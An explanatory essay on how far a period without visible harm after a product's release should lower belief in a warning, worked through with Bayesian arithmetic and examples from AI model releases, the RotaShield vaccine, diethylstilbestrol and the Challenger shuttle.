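# How to update on predicted rare or delayed harms when early outcomes after a release look benign

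## What a quiet period after a release can show

The developer of a new drug, machine or computer program sometimes warns that it could cause harm that is rare, slow to appear or hard to trace. Many people use the product after its release, and for months or years little goes visibly wrong. Some observers conclude that the warning was mistaken and that the people who gave it should be taken less seriously next time. Others reply that nobody should have expected to see the harm so soon.

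AI companies have set off this dispute more than once. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that writes text, because it feared misuse. It released the model that November, after the feared harms had not appeared, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. In May 2026 Vicens, in *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated*, reported that early alarm about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software flaws, looked excessive after a month. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, thought the lack of visible disasters was weak evidence either way. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, approvingly quotes the writer Casey Mock's verdict that forecasts of AI doom have been wrong "nearly without exception". The blog Astral Codex Ten has a standard reply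 to people who argue from one past false alarm, which is that other worries did come true and the false alarm does not show which kind the present worry is.

Probability theory gives a way to work out how much a particular quiet period should change a particular belief. A quiet period is the time after a release in which observers have seen few or none of the harms the warning described. Visible harm is harm that somebody has noticed and traced to the product.

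### Prior, posterior and likelihood ratio

Suppose that before the product comes out, a person gives the warning a 30% chance of being true. This is their prior, and the posterior is the probability they give it after taking the quiet period into account. To calculate the posterior, they need the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the quiet period if the warning is true divided by its probability if the warning is false. Downey uses the same comparison to define evidence in *Absence of Evidence*. An observation counts in favour of a hypothesis if it is more likely under that hypothesis than under the alternative, and against it if it is less likely.

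The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 30% belief is odds of 0.30 to 0.70, or 3 to 7. Bayes' rule then takes one line:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If a quiet period is half as likely when the warning is true as when it is false, the ratio is one half, the odds go from 3:7 to 3:14, and the belief falls from 30% to about 18%. If it is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the belief stays at 30%. A quiet period is what we would expect after the release of a harmless product, but it may be nearly as likely after the release of a dangerous one, and the odds change only to the extent that the two likelihoods differ.

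### How much harm should have been visible by now

To find the likelihood ratio, one has to work out how much visible harm the warning implied for the period in question. Call that number m:

m = rate of harm per unit of exposure × exposure × share of harms whose latency has passed × detection probability

Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred, measured in units that suit the product, such as users, doses, flights, miles or years. Latency is the delay between the use that causes a harm and the moment anyone could see it. Detection probability is the chance that somebody notices a harm that has occurred and traces it to its cause. The rate of harm per unit of use, multiplied by exposure, gives the number of harms that the use so far will cause. The number observed so far leaves out harms that have yet to surface and those that nobody has connected with the product.

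If harms strike independently of one another, the chance of seeing none at all is e^(−m), where e is the constant 2.718. The reason is simple enough. Cut the period into a very large number n of slices, each with a chance m/n of containing a visible harm. All the slices stay empty with probability (1 − m/n)^n, and as the slices get thinner that expression settles at e^(−m). Where the rival view is that the product is harmless, silence is certain on that view, so the likelihood ratio is simply e^(−m) and

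posterior odds = prior odds × e^(−m)

Suppose someone warns that a product will cause one disaster a decade, each too large to miss or misattribute, and six months pass without one. The rate is 0.1 a year, the exposure is half a year, and the last two factors are both 1, so m = 0.05. If the warning is true, the chance of six quiet months is e^(−0.05), or about 95%. The odds that the warning is true fall from 0.429 to 0.408, so a 30% belief in it becomes 29%.

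A warning of frequent harm might imply that five visible events should have occurred by the same date. Here m = 5, and if the warning is right, the chance of seeing none is e^(−5), about 0.7%. The same 30% belief then falls to about 0.3%. Even for the same product and the same six months without a visible event, the resulting beliefs can differ a hundredfold solely because the two warnings implied different numbers of events.

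| Expected visible harms (m) | Chance of silence if the warning is true | Belief after silence, from 30% | Quiet time needed, for a once-a-decade disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 29% | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 61% | 21% | 5 years |
| 1 | 37% | 14% | 10 years |
| 2 | 14% | 5% | 20 years |
| 3 | 5% | 2% | 30 years |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 50 years |

The "rule of three" that statisticians use in drug trials comes from the row for m = 3, where the chance of seeing no harms is only 5%.

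In real disputes, the rival view may also predict some harm, in which case only the difference between the two forecasts counts. If believers expected five visible events and sceptics expected four, a quiet period would be surprising on both views, and belief in the harm would fall only as much as if m were 1. Harms may also come in clusters, because a single flaw can cause many at once. For the same average number of harms, clustering makes a quiet period more likely than e^(−m), so the quiet period is weaker evidence.

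Vagueness about the rate matters more than either. Many warnings combine a claim that harm will be common with a claim that it will be rare but terrible. Suppose someone splits their 30% evenly between the frequent version (m = 5) and the rare one (m = 0.05). After the quiet period, the frequent version falls from 15% to about 0.1%, while the rare version rises from 15% to 17% because it gains some of the probability that the frequent version lost. The total drops from 30% to 17%. So a person who started out worried about both and now talks only about rare disasters may be reasoning properly, provided they also admit to being less worried overall.

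### What wide adoption adds

Defenders of a product often point to how many people use it. In the formula, adoption affects only exposure. More use means more chances for harm to have occurred, so a quiet period after heavy use lowers belief in the predicted harm more than one after light use.

A product's popularity is not separate evidence that it is safe. People take up a product because it is useful, cheap or fashionable, and a hazard they cannot see will not put them off. The product would be about as popular with the hazard as without it, so the likelihood ratio for its popularity is close to 1. If users would notice the harm and leave, their staying is some evidence against the harm, but that evidence belongs in the estimate of detection probability and should not be counted again as popularity.

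The other factors can make m much smaller. For example, suppose we give a 30% probability to a warning that a product causes one serious injury for every 100,000 people who use it for a year. Two million people use it for six months, which makes a million user-years and, if the warning is right, ten expected injuries. If we set m at 10 and no injuries have been reported, the probability that the warning is right falls to about 0.002%. But if only 40% of the injuries would have surfaced by now, and doctors would trace one in twenty of those to the product, m is 10 × 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.2, and the probability falls only to 26%. With twice as many users, it would fall to 22%. If none of the injuries could surface within six months, m would be zero regardless of the number of users.

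The measure of exposure also has to fit the harm. If the warning is that criminals will misuse a program, the relevant measure is how many criminals try. A hundred million people drafting letters with it provide almost no evidence about whether the warning is right.

### Why silence must count for something

Some people who believe a warning treat the quiet that follows as no evidence against it, or even as a bad sign. The essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* gives an example from 1942, when the California politician Earl Warren testified before a congressional hearing about the supposed danger of sabotage by Japanese-Americans. When a questioner pointed out that there had been no sabotage, Warren called its absence "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it convinced him that the saboteurs were waiting for their moment. A secret network might have waited, but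 an absence of sabotage was more likely if no network existed, so the quiet had to count against Warren's belief, even if only slightly.

A companion essay, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, states the general rule: the average of the posteriors a person might end up with, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the prior. Mathematicians know it as the law of total expectation, as LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* notes. Written out for a product release, it reads:

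prior = P(harm seen) × belief if harm is seen + P(silence) × belief if there is silence

The probability given to the warning before the release must lie between the probability it would have after a visible disaster and the probability it would have without one. So if a disaster would raise belief in the warning, the lack of one must lower it.

A quiet period can lower belief in a rare harm much less than the harm itself would raise it. In the case of the once-a-decade disaster, a person with a prior of 30% should see about a 1.5% chance of the disaster happening within six months. If it happened, their belief would rise 70 points to certainty, since the rival view ruled it out. In the other 98.5% of cases, their belief would fall by about one point. The two changes cancel when each is multiplied by its chance. A person who holds this view should therefore expect in advance to become slightly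 less worried almost every time they check. They cannot claim both that a disaster would have vindicated them and that its absence leaves their belief unchanged.

The same rule applies to sceptics. Six quiet months nearly refute a prediction of harm only if the prediction implied that harm was very likely to appear within six months, and often nobody had claimed that.

### How fast to lose trust in the people who warned

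The same arithmetic applies to judging a forecaster. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* considers the fear that arming Ukraine would provoke a Russian nuclear strike. In its example, an observer starts out thinking two theories equally likely. Under one, each new type of weapon sent has a 2% chance of provoking a strike, and under the other it has no chance. After three deliveries without a strike, the observer's probability for the first theory has fallen only from 50% to 48.5%. Commentators who said the worriers had been wrong three times were treating a 2% warning as a firm prediction.

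A confident forecaster should lose credit much faster. In another of the post's examples, a pundit puts the chance that an election will end in dictatorship at 90%. A listener who had put it at one in ten million, but trusts the pundit's judgement as much as their own, settles on 45%. After three elections without a dictatorship, the listener's estimate should fall to 0.09%. The 2% forecaster and the 90% forecaster have each raised three alarms that no disaster followed, so counting alarms would rank them as equals.

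Repeated warnings raise a further difficulty when each release is more powerful than the last. In the post's example, a doctor warns a patient against taking 100 mg of an untested drug, then 250, then 500. Each dose turns out safe, the patient stops listening, and 1,000 mg is fatal. The safe outcomes were evidence about the early doses. They may even make the next dose look riskier. If the doctor is sure that one of ten rising doses will be the first lethal one but has no idea which, the first dose carries a one-in-ten risk. After three safe doses, the fourth carries a one-in-seven risk.

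That reasoning depends on the danger growing with each step and eventually arriving. Astral Codex Ten accepts that it fails for the elections, because a dictatorship doesn't become more likely with each vote, but holds that it works for AI, because it would be surprising if AI never became dangerous at any level of ability. Many sceptics reject that premise. Someone who doubts that a lethal dose exists should count each safe step as evidence against one, and how much it counts depends on how likely they had thought it was that the threshold would be that low.

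### Five explanations of silence

When no harm has appeared, one or more of the following will explain it.

- There is no hazard, or one far smaller than the warning implied.
- Too little exposure has built up. The hazard is real, but people have not yet used the product enough, or in the way that matters.
- Latency has not run out, so the use that will cause the harm has already taken place and the harm itself is still to come.
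- Detection is poor: harm is occurring, and nobody has noticed it or connected it with the product.
- Prevention worked. The warning led people to take precautions, and these stopped the harm.

Only the first explanation means the warning is false. Under the others, the warning can still be true despite the quiet period, and each calls for a different check: counting relevant use, waiting, searching harder, or comparing places with and without the precautions. When Wiblin discussed the absence of Mythos disasters, he named three of these explanations: working guardrails (prevention), stealthy breaches (detection) and inertia among attackers (exposure).

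In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, the philosopher of science Brewer argues that the main use of absent evidence is to point researchers to such checks. He observes that scientists who study the deep past often draw on missing evidence even where they had little hope of finding any, and he thinks the probabilistic account fails to make sense of this practice. In his view, the scientists are justified because the gap gives them a scaffold for investigating related hypotheses. The two accounts are compatible here, since a silence with m = 0.05 barely changes the odds but may still be a good reason to find out whether anyone has been looking.

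Prevention is the hardest of the five to handle, because when people heed a warning and prevent the harm, they also remove the evidence that the warning was right. Once people have acted, a quiet period tests only the claim that the product will cause harm, not the claim that it would cause harm if nobody acted. The rate in the formula should therefore be the rate with precautions in place. If a product would have caused five visible harms and the precautions stop 99% of them, m is 0.05 and belief in the underlying hazard stays at 29%.

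Still, the explanation had to be credible before the release. Suppose a believer would have given the precautions only a 10% chance of working that well, and otherwise expected them to do nothing. A quiet period then had about a 10% chance if the hazard was real, so the believer's 30% should fall to about 4%. To stay near 29%, they need evidence that the precautions prevented the harm, such as a record of attempts that the safeguards blocked.

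## Medicines: side effects too rare or too slow for trials to catch

A new medicine usually goes on sale after trials in a few thousand people, whom researchers follow for months or a few years. A side effect that occurs in one patient in 10,000 can easily go undetected in such trials, and one that takes twenty years to appear certainly will. Doctors therefore often have to estimate the rate of harm from a treatment that has not yet harmed anyone in their records. Statisticians call this the zero-numerator problem.

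### The rule of three

Suppose a drug harms each patient with probability p, independently of the others. One patient escapes harm with probability 1 − p, and all n patients escape with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the risk at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance, set

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. With 300 patients and no harm, the upper bound is 1 in 100.

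The statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in 1983. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting complication rates of zero for new keyhole operations. The paper applied the rule to published series of appendix and gall-bladder operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper bound on the rate of these outcomes ranged from 4 to 120 per 1,000 operations, depending on the size of the series.

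A clean record makes a risk above 3/n hard to believe, because at that risk at least one of the n patients would have been harmed more than 95% of the time. The true risk may still be far below 3/n, or zero, or even above 3/n if the patients were lucky. The rule does not mean there is a 5% probability that the risk is above 3/n, because calculating that probability requires a prior. It also covers only harms that the doctors would have noticed while they were watching.

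The rule of three limits the average number of harms expected in the next n patients to three. The actual number can be higher by chance, but some people also misread the rule to mean that it will be at most three. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) correct this misreading in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, and suggest four as the limit on the actual number in a second group of the same size.

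Among n patients, the expected number of visible harms, m, is 3 when the harm rate is 3/n. Seeing no harm in 300 patients is therefore strong evidence against a predicted harm rate of one in 50, but very weak evidence against a predicted rate of one in 10,000.

### Choosing a single number

An upper bound on a risk is hard to use in making a decision. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) discuss an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. A long-used contrast agent, a substance that makes organs show up on scans, causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has such a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk, while the raw proportion is zero. Neither figure helps a hospital much in choosing between the two agents.

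A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior spread over all the possible risks. Winkler and colleagues use the beta distribution, which has two settings, a and b, and carries as much information as having already seen a reactions in a + b patients. After n further patients without a reaction, the expected risk is

a / (a + b + n)

Statisticians who do not want to favour any answer in advance often choose an "uninformative" prior, but there are several. Setting a and b to 1 treats every risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and gives an expected risk of 0.59% after the 167 patients. Setting both to 0.5, which is also standard, gives 0.30%. The expected risk approaches zero as a and b do. The choice matters here because none of the 167 patients had the side effect, so the top of the fraction comes entirely from the prior. In most problems, the data soon make such differences negligible.

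Tuyl and colleagues favour the uniform prior, with a and b at 1, which agrees closely with the rule of three. Winkler and colleagues object that all these priors put half their probability on risks above 50%, which no radiologist would believe of a contrast agent. They prefer a prior based on what people already know. For example, someone might expect the new agent to have the same risk as the old one, 0.15%, before seeing any results, and think there is a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. A beta distribution with a = 0.042 and b = 27.96 fits these judgements. After the 167 patients, the expected risk falls to 0.022%, about a seventh of the old agent's.

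That is a steep fall for so little data. Even at the old agent's rate, 78% of groups of 167 patients would have had no reactions. The expected risk falls so far because the fitted curve puts about two-thirds of its probability on risks below one in a million and gets its average from a thin tail of much higher risks, which the clean record mostly removes. A person who thought the new agent was probably much like the old one would need a different curve with the same average. If their prior carried as much information as 5,000 patients, the expected risk would fall only to 0.145%. An informed prior is useful, but the whole curve has to match what the person believes, including the part near zero.

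Winkler and colleagues argue more convincingly that deliberate caution can be dangerous. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives, for a disorder that affects about one baby in 250,000. To work out whether she had it, her parents needed the test's false-positive rate, but there had been no false positives so far. The rule of three allows a rate of up to 3 in 13,000. Using that cautious upper limit makes a false alarm more likely and puts the chance that she was ill below 2%. An informed prior gave an expected rate of 1 in 14,000 and a 5.3% chance that she was ill, so the cautious figure would have led everyone to worry too little about her.

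In *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, Quigley and Revie (2011) looked for a single estimate that needs no prior. They consider how likely a second sample of the same size is to contain no more events than the first, and choose the estimate that minimizes the largest expected error in that forecast. For zero events in n patients, the estimate is roughly 2/(5n), or 0.24% for the contrast agent.

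| Method, after 167 patients with no reaction | Estimated risk | Reactions per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Raw proportion | 0 | 0 |
| Rule of three (upper bound) | 1.8% | 180 |
| Uniform prior (expected risk) | 0.59% | 59 |
| Prior with a and b at 0.5 (expected risk) | 0.30% | 30 |
| The 2/(5n) estimate | 0.24% | 24 |
| Informed prior (expected risk) | 0.022% | 2 |
| For comparison: the old agent's known risk | 0.15% | 15 |

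The 2/(5n) estimate is a reasonable guess at an unknown rate, but it can make a treatment look safer than the evidence warrants. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson apply it to a hospital that has changed how it treats sepsis. The national rate of avoidable deaths was 1%, and the hospital has had none in 50 patients. The estimate is 0.8%, which they take as a sign of improvement. Yet if the hospital's rate were still 1%, it would have a 61% chance of seeing no avoidable deaths in 50 patients. The estimate drops below the old rate as soon as the old rate predicts more than 0.4 events, and at that point there is still a 67% chance of seeing none even if the rate hasn't changed.

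If a warning named a rate, the person judging it can often put that rate into Bayes' rule instead of choosing among these estimates.

### RotaShield: one extra case in 10,000

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children, and in the late 1990s it put about 50,000 American children in hospital each year. On 31 August 1998 US regulators licensed RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine made by the drug company Wyeth. One known worry was intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one segment of intestine folds into the next. Unvaccinated infants also get it, and *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), puts the ordinary rate at one infant in 2,000 to 3,000 before the first birthday.

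The trials had produced weak evidence of a risk. According to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine for the Prevention of Rotavirus Gastroenteritis Among Children* (1999), five of 10,054 infants who received a vaccine of this family had the obstruction, against one of 4,633 who received a placebo. Almost 7,000 infants had received RotaShield at the licensed strength, and two of the five cases were in RotaShield recipients. If the vaccines had no effect, at least five of the six cases would still fall in the vaccinated group about 39% of the time. CDC thought the link was probably a coincidence of timing, but the package insert listed the obstruction as a possible side effect, and CDC called for monitoring after the release.

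Researchers later put the excess risk at about one case per 10,000 vaccinated infants. At that rate, the chance that a trial with 10,000 vaccinated infants contains no case caused by the vaccine is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ e^(−1) ≈ 37%

For the nearly 7,000 infants who received RotaShield itself, the chance is 50%. Even if the trials contained an extra case or two, nobody could have told them apart from the ordinary ones. All five trial cases followed a second or third dose, but the vaccine's risk turned out to be greatest after the first, so most of the five may have been unrelated to it.

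The warning came from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, a national database to which doctors, manufacturers and parents report illnesses after vaccination. According to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, the database had received four reports of intussusception after other vaccines in the previous eight years. Between December 1998 and early June 1999 it received ten after RotaShield, and by early July the total had reached 15. Most of the infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose.

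In *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, CDC used an estimated 1.5 million doses and the usual rate of intussusception in New York to calculate that 14 to 16 infants would have developed it by chance in the week after a dose. The database held only 11 such cases for those doses, so anyone who took the reports as a complete count would have concluded that the vaccine was harmless.

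CDC knew that the count was incomplete. In *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance*, Verstraeten, Baughman and colleagues (2001) later estimated that the database had caught 47% of cases, by matching its reports against cases that two other studies had found independently. If a database contains about half of the cases on an independent list, it has probably caught about half of all cases. At that rate, 11 reports imply about 23 real cases, well above the number expected by chance. The share reported was probably even lower in early July. By the end of the year the database held 112 reports of obstructions that had begun before mid-August, so most of the reports came in after CDC had drawn attention to the problem.

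Two smaller sources also suggested a risk, but their evidence was weak. In a Californian health plan, the rate in the week after a dose was 5.7 times that in unvaccinated infants, but this rested on a single case and the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50. Minnesota had a similar rate among recently vaccinated infants. On 16 July 1999 CDC advised doctors to postpone vaccination until November. The rotavirus season was still months away in most of the country and better data were on the way, so the delay would do little harm. In October CDC's advisory committee withdrew its recommendation, and Wyeth took the vaccine off the market.

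Better data confirmed the risk. Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues (2001), in *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine*, compared 429 infants who had had the obstruction with 1,763 healthy infants of the same age born in the same hospitals. The odds of an obstruction were about 22 times higher 3 to 14 days after a first dose. They estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. A study of health-plan members found a rate of about 1 in 11,000. Peter and Myers (2002), in *Intussusception, Rotavirus, and Oral Vaccines*, report that an expert panel settled on about 1 in 10,000, with a range of 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 12,000.

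Some analyses of total hospital admissions found a much smaller increase. A ten-state analysis implied one extra admission per 66,000 to 302,000 vaccinated infants, and total admissions in New York did not rise appreciably. One proposed explanation was that the vaccine had brought forward obstructions that would have happened anyway. The panel considered this unproven, and CDC later reported that vaccinated infants had no lower risk than others after three weeks, which counts against this explanation.

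The national totals were in any case a poor way to detect a rare side effect, because only about 13% of infants had received the vaccine. If three to five infants per 10,000 ordinarily develop the condition, one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants would raise the national total by only 3% or 4%, which is hard to distinguish from normal year-to-year variation.

The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines ran much larger trials, with more than 60,000 infants each. According to *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants*, these trials were large enough to detect a risk like RotaShield's, and they found no excess cases. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* notes that after the release, researchers in several countries found one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants. If half the infants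 in a trial of 60,000 received the vaccine, a risk of that size would cause 0.3 to 1.8 extra cases on average. The chance of seeing no extra cases would be 74% at the low end of that range and 17% at the high end. The clean trials were therefore good evidence that the new vaccines were safer than RotaShield, but they did little to rule out a smaller risk.

### Diethylstilbestrol: cancers in the next generation

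RotaShield's harm appeared within weeks of a dose, so each vaccinated infant soon added to the evidence. In *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*, published in November 1999, CDC could assure parents that children vaccinated before July who were still well were no longer at increased risk. Parents of children exposed to diethylstilbestrol could not have been given the same assurance, because its harms could take many years to appear.

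Diethylstilbestrol, or DES, is a synthetic oestrogen that doctors gave to pregnant women from the 1940s to try to prevent miscarriage. Several million mothers and unborn children in the United States were exposed to it. In a trial published in 1953, William Dieckmann and colleagues gave DES or a placebo to about 1,600 pregnant women in Chicago. The trial was large enough to show that DES did not prevent miscarriages, but it could not have shown how the drug would affect the women's daughters as young adults, because they were still small children when the results were published.

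In April 1971 the Boston doctors Arthur Herbst, Howard Ulfelder and David Poskanzer described eight patients aged 15 to 22 with a form of vaginal cancer that was extremely rare at that age. Seven of the eight mothers had taken DES during the pregnancy, compared with none of the mothers of 32 comparable women without the cancer. That November the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned doctors against giving DES to pregnant women. Later studies put the risk of this cancer at about one in 1,000 exposed daughters.

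That is ten times RotaShield's excess risk. If the cancers had appeared within weeks, doctors would probably have noticed them in the first year or two of wide use. They went unnoticed for about two decades because hardly any of the daughters fell ill before their teens.

More users in the first five years would not have helped doctors detect the harm by then. Suppose enough women had taken DES in that time to expose 500,000 daughters. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 500 of those daughters would eventually develop the cancer. But at the end of the five years, none of them would be older than five, so doctors could expect to see practically no cases.

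For DES, the useful measure of exposure was the number of exposed daughters who had reached the age at which the cancer appears. In 1965, 10,000 exposed daughters born in 1945 would have provided more evidence than a million born in 1960. Extra users can reveal a slow harm sooner if the delay varies enough that a few cases come early. If one in a hundred of the cancers had appeared by the age of five, 500,000 exposed daughters would have produced about five early cases. Too few of the DES cases came early for this to work.

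By 1955, doctors had good reason to think it less likely that DES caused common, immediate harm to mothers or newborns, but no reason to think the same of harm that would appear in daughters at the age of twenty.

The harm was also hard to detect because the cancer developed in the daughters of women who had taken DES. A study that followed only the mothers would have missed it however long it ran. Eight cases stood out because the cancer was so unusual in young women. If DES had caused the same number of cases of a common cancer, a few hospital doctors would probably not have noticed.

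### What regulators do after approval

Drug regulators now treat approval as the start of further study. The cheapest tool is the spontaneous report, which a doctor, patient or manufacturer sends in when an illness follows a treatment. A national database of these reports covers every user and can reveal a problem within months, as it did for RotaShield. But many cases are never reported, some reports describe coincidences, and the database doesn't count people who took the product and stayed well. CDC attributed its success with RotaShield to a distinctive illness that came soon after vaccination, at a rate of about one in 10,000. It expected disorders with a delayed or gradual onset to be harder to assess. A low number of reports of a slow or common illness is only weak evidence of safety, because a doctor who sees a case has little reason to connect it with a drug the patient took years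 ago.

Researchers need a comparison to find out whether a product causes an illness. They can compare how often ill people and similar well people took the product, as Murphy and colleagues did. They can also compare the illness rate among users with the rate among non-users. Or they can compare each patient's risk just after a dose with the same patient's risk at other times, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between users and non-users.

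Regulators can arrange for such studies before any alarm. As a condition of RotaShield's licence, Wyeth had to pay for the study in the Californian health plan. The FDA later sponsored a programme that used the records of several health plans. In *Intussusception Risk after Rotavirus Vaccination in U.S. Infants*, Yih, Lieu and colleagues used data from three of these plans to study the newer rotavirus vaccines. They searched diagnosis and procedure codes for possible cases, then checked the medical records. The check matters because in the health-plan study of RotaShield, medical records confirmed only 60% of the 67 cases found by the computer search.

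Follow-up has to last long enough for the feared harm to appear. Three weeks after each dose was enough to find nearly all of RotaShield's extra cases. The FDA recommends following patients for fifteen years after gene therapies that insert material into their DNA, because these might cause cancer years later. Researchers also have to keep records of who receives a product while it is still in use. By the time the DES daughters fell ill, their mothers' prescriptions were about two decades old, and many of the mothers no longer knew what they had taken.

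## The Space Shuttle: twenty-four safe flights before Challenger

Before Challenger took off on 28 January 1986, NASA had flown the space shuttle only 24 times, all without losing a crew. Researchers testing a drug, by comparison, can usually follow hundreds or thousands of patients. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, the seals in a joint of the right-hand booster rocket had failed to hold back hot gas, causing the accident.

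NASA officials had known for years that hot gas was damaging these seals, but they continued the flights partly because the shuttle kept returning safely. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, complained in his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, that NASA's pre-flight reviews often accepted a risk because the shuttle had flown with it before without failure.

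### Estimates a thousandfold apart

Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

Engineers disagreed about the risk. For the main engines alone, those at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated it at 1 in 10,000, those at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman made his own rough estimate from about 250,000 seconds of running, most of it on test stands. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times, but only three times in the second half of that period. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds, or 500 missions' worth of running for one engine, would bring at least one more surprise, which made the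 risk about 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

Solid-fuel rockets, the type used for the Shuttle's boosters, had a longer record. Louis Ullian, a safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

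### What 24 flights could show

Nobody could overlook the loss of a shuttle, and it would happen during the flight itself, so latency and detection don't complicate the sum. Only exposure matters. The chance of 24 safe flights is

- at a risk of 1 in 100: 0.99^24 ≈ 0.79
- at a risk of 1 in 100,000: 0.99999^24 ≈ 0.9998

The safe flights were therefore only about 1.27 times as likely if the managers' estimate was right as if the engineers' was. Someone who had given the engineers' estimate a 30% chance of being right and the managers' 70% should have lowered the 30% to about 25%. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/24 on the risk per flight, so the flights did not rule out a risk of one in ten. NASA would have needed about 300 flights without a loss for a clean record to be as unlikely as 5% under the engineers' estimate. It flew nine in 1985, its busiest year until then, and at that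 pace 300 flights would have taken 33 years.

The loss of Challenger on the 25th flight changed the odds far more than the 24 safe flights had. A loss on any given flight is 1,000 times as likely if the risk is 1 in 100, the engineers' figure, as it is if the risk is 1 in 100,000. Someone who gave the engineers' figure only a 1% chance of being right before the first flight should have given it about an 89% chance after the accident.

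| Record | Chance at 1 in 100 | Chance at 1 in 100,000 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 safe flights | 79% | 99.98% | 0.79 |
| 24 safe flights, then a loss | 0.8% | 0.001% | about 790 |
| Exactly two losses in 135 flights | 24% | 0.00009% | about 260,000 |

The last row shows the shuttle's final record. NASA lost Columbia in 2003 and retired the fleet in 2011, after two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. It had redesigned the booster joints after Challenger, so the flights did not all test the same design, but no plausible adjustment for that would make the managers' figure credible. Between the two accidents, the shuttle flew safely 87 times in a row. If the risk were 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of a run that long would be 42%.

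### Damage to the seals

In January 1986 nobody had the record of later flights, but NASA had better evidence than the number of safe flights. Feynman argued that if the true risk had been 1 in 100,000, engineers would have seen almost nothing but perfect flights. If the risk was much higher, they could expect troubles and near failures before an accident, and they had seen many. These are precursors, lesser events which show that some of the steps leading to the feared harm can occur.

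Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup, and a layer of putty was supposed to keep hot gas away from both. Neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected the gas to touch the rings, according to the Rogers Commission. In a 1977 test, engineers filled a booster case with water under pressure and found that the joint opened slightly when the design required it to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called it unacceptable to leave the design unchanged, but NASA did so.

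The first damage appeared on the second flight, in November 1981, when gas eroded a ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. The commission's flight-by-flight list includes erosion, soot or heat marks on seals from two of the first nine flights (one pair of boosters sank before anyone could inspect it) and from 12 of the next 15. Damage became more common partly because technicians began testing the main booster joints for leaks at a higher air pressure early in 1984. The higher pressure could blow holes in the putty and give the gas a path to the rings. This hazard was smaller on the earlier flights.

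Cold was a second influence. The joint that destroyed Challenger was a field joint, meaning one assembled at the launch site. Seven earlier flights had damage or heat marks in field joints, at joint temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, and those seven alone do not show much of a pattern. The pattern became clear when the Rogers Commission also plotted the flights without damage. All four flights with joints below 65°F had damage or heat marks, compared with three of the 19 warmer flights. If temperature had made no difference, the four coldest flights would all have been among the seven affected only about once in 250 times. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the 65°F dividing line was chosen after looking at the data, but the undamaged flights were still informative when sorted by temperature.

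Laboratory tests in 1985 also linked cold to poor sealing. Thiokol squeezed a ring between metal plates, then moved the plates apart to imitate the joint opening. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In flight, the ring had to seal within a fraction of a second.

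Challenger's joints were at about 31°F (−1°C), 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight, so none of the twenty-four safe flights had tested them in such cold. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, but their managers overruled them. The Rogers Commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know of that advice or of the recent trouble with the seals, and that they would very probably have decided against launching if they had.

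### "It held" and "it was not meant to happen"

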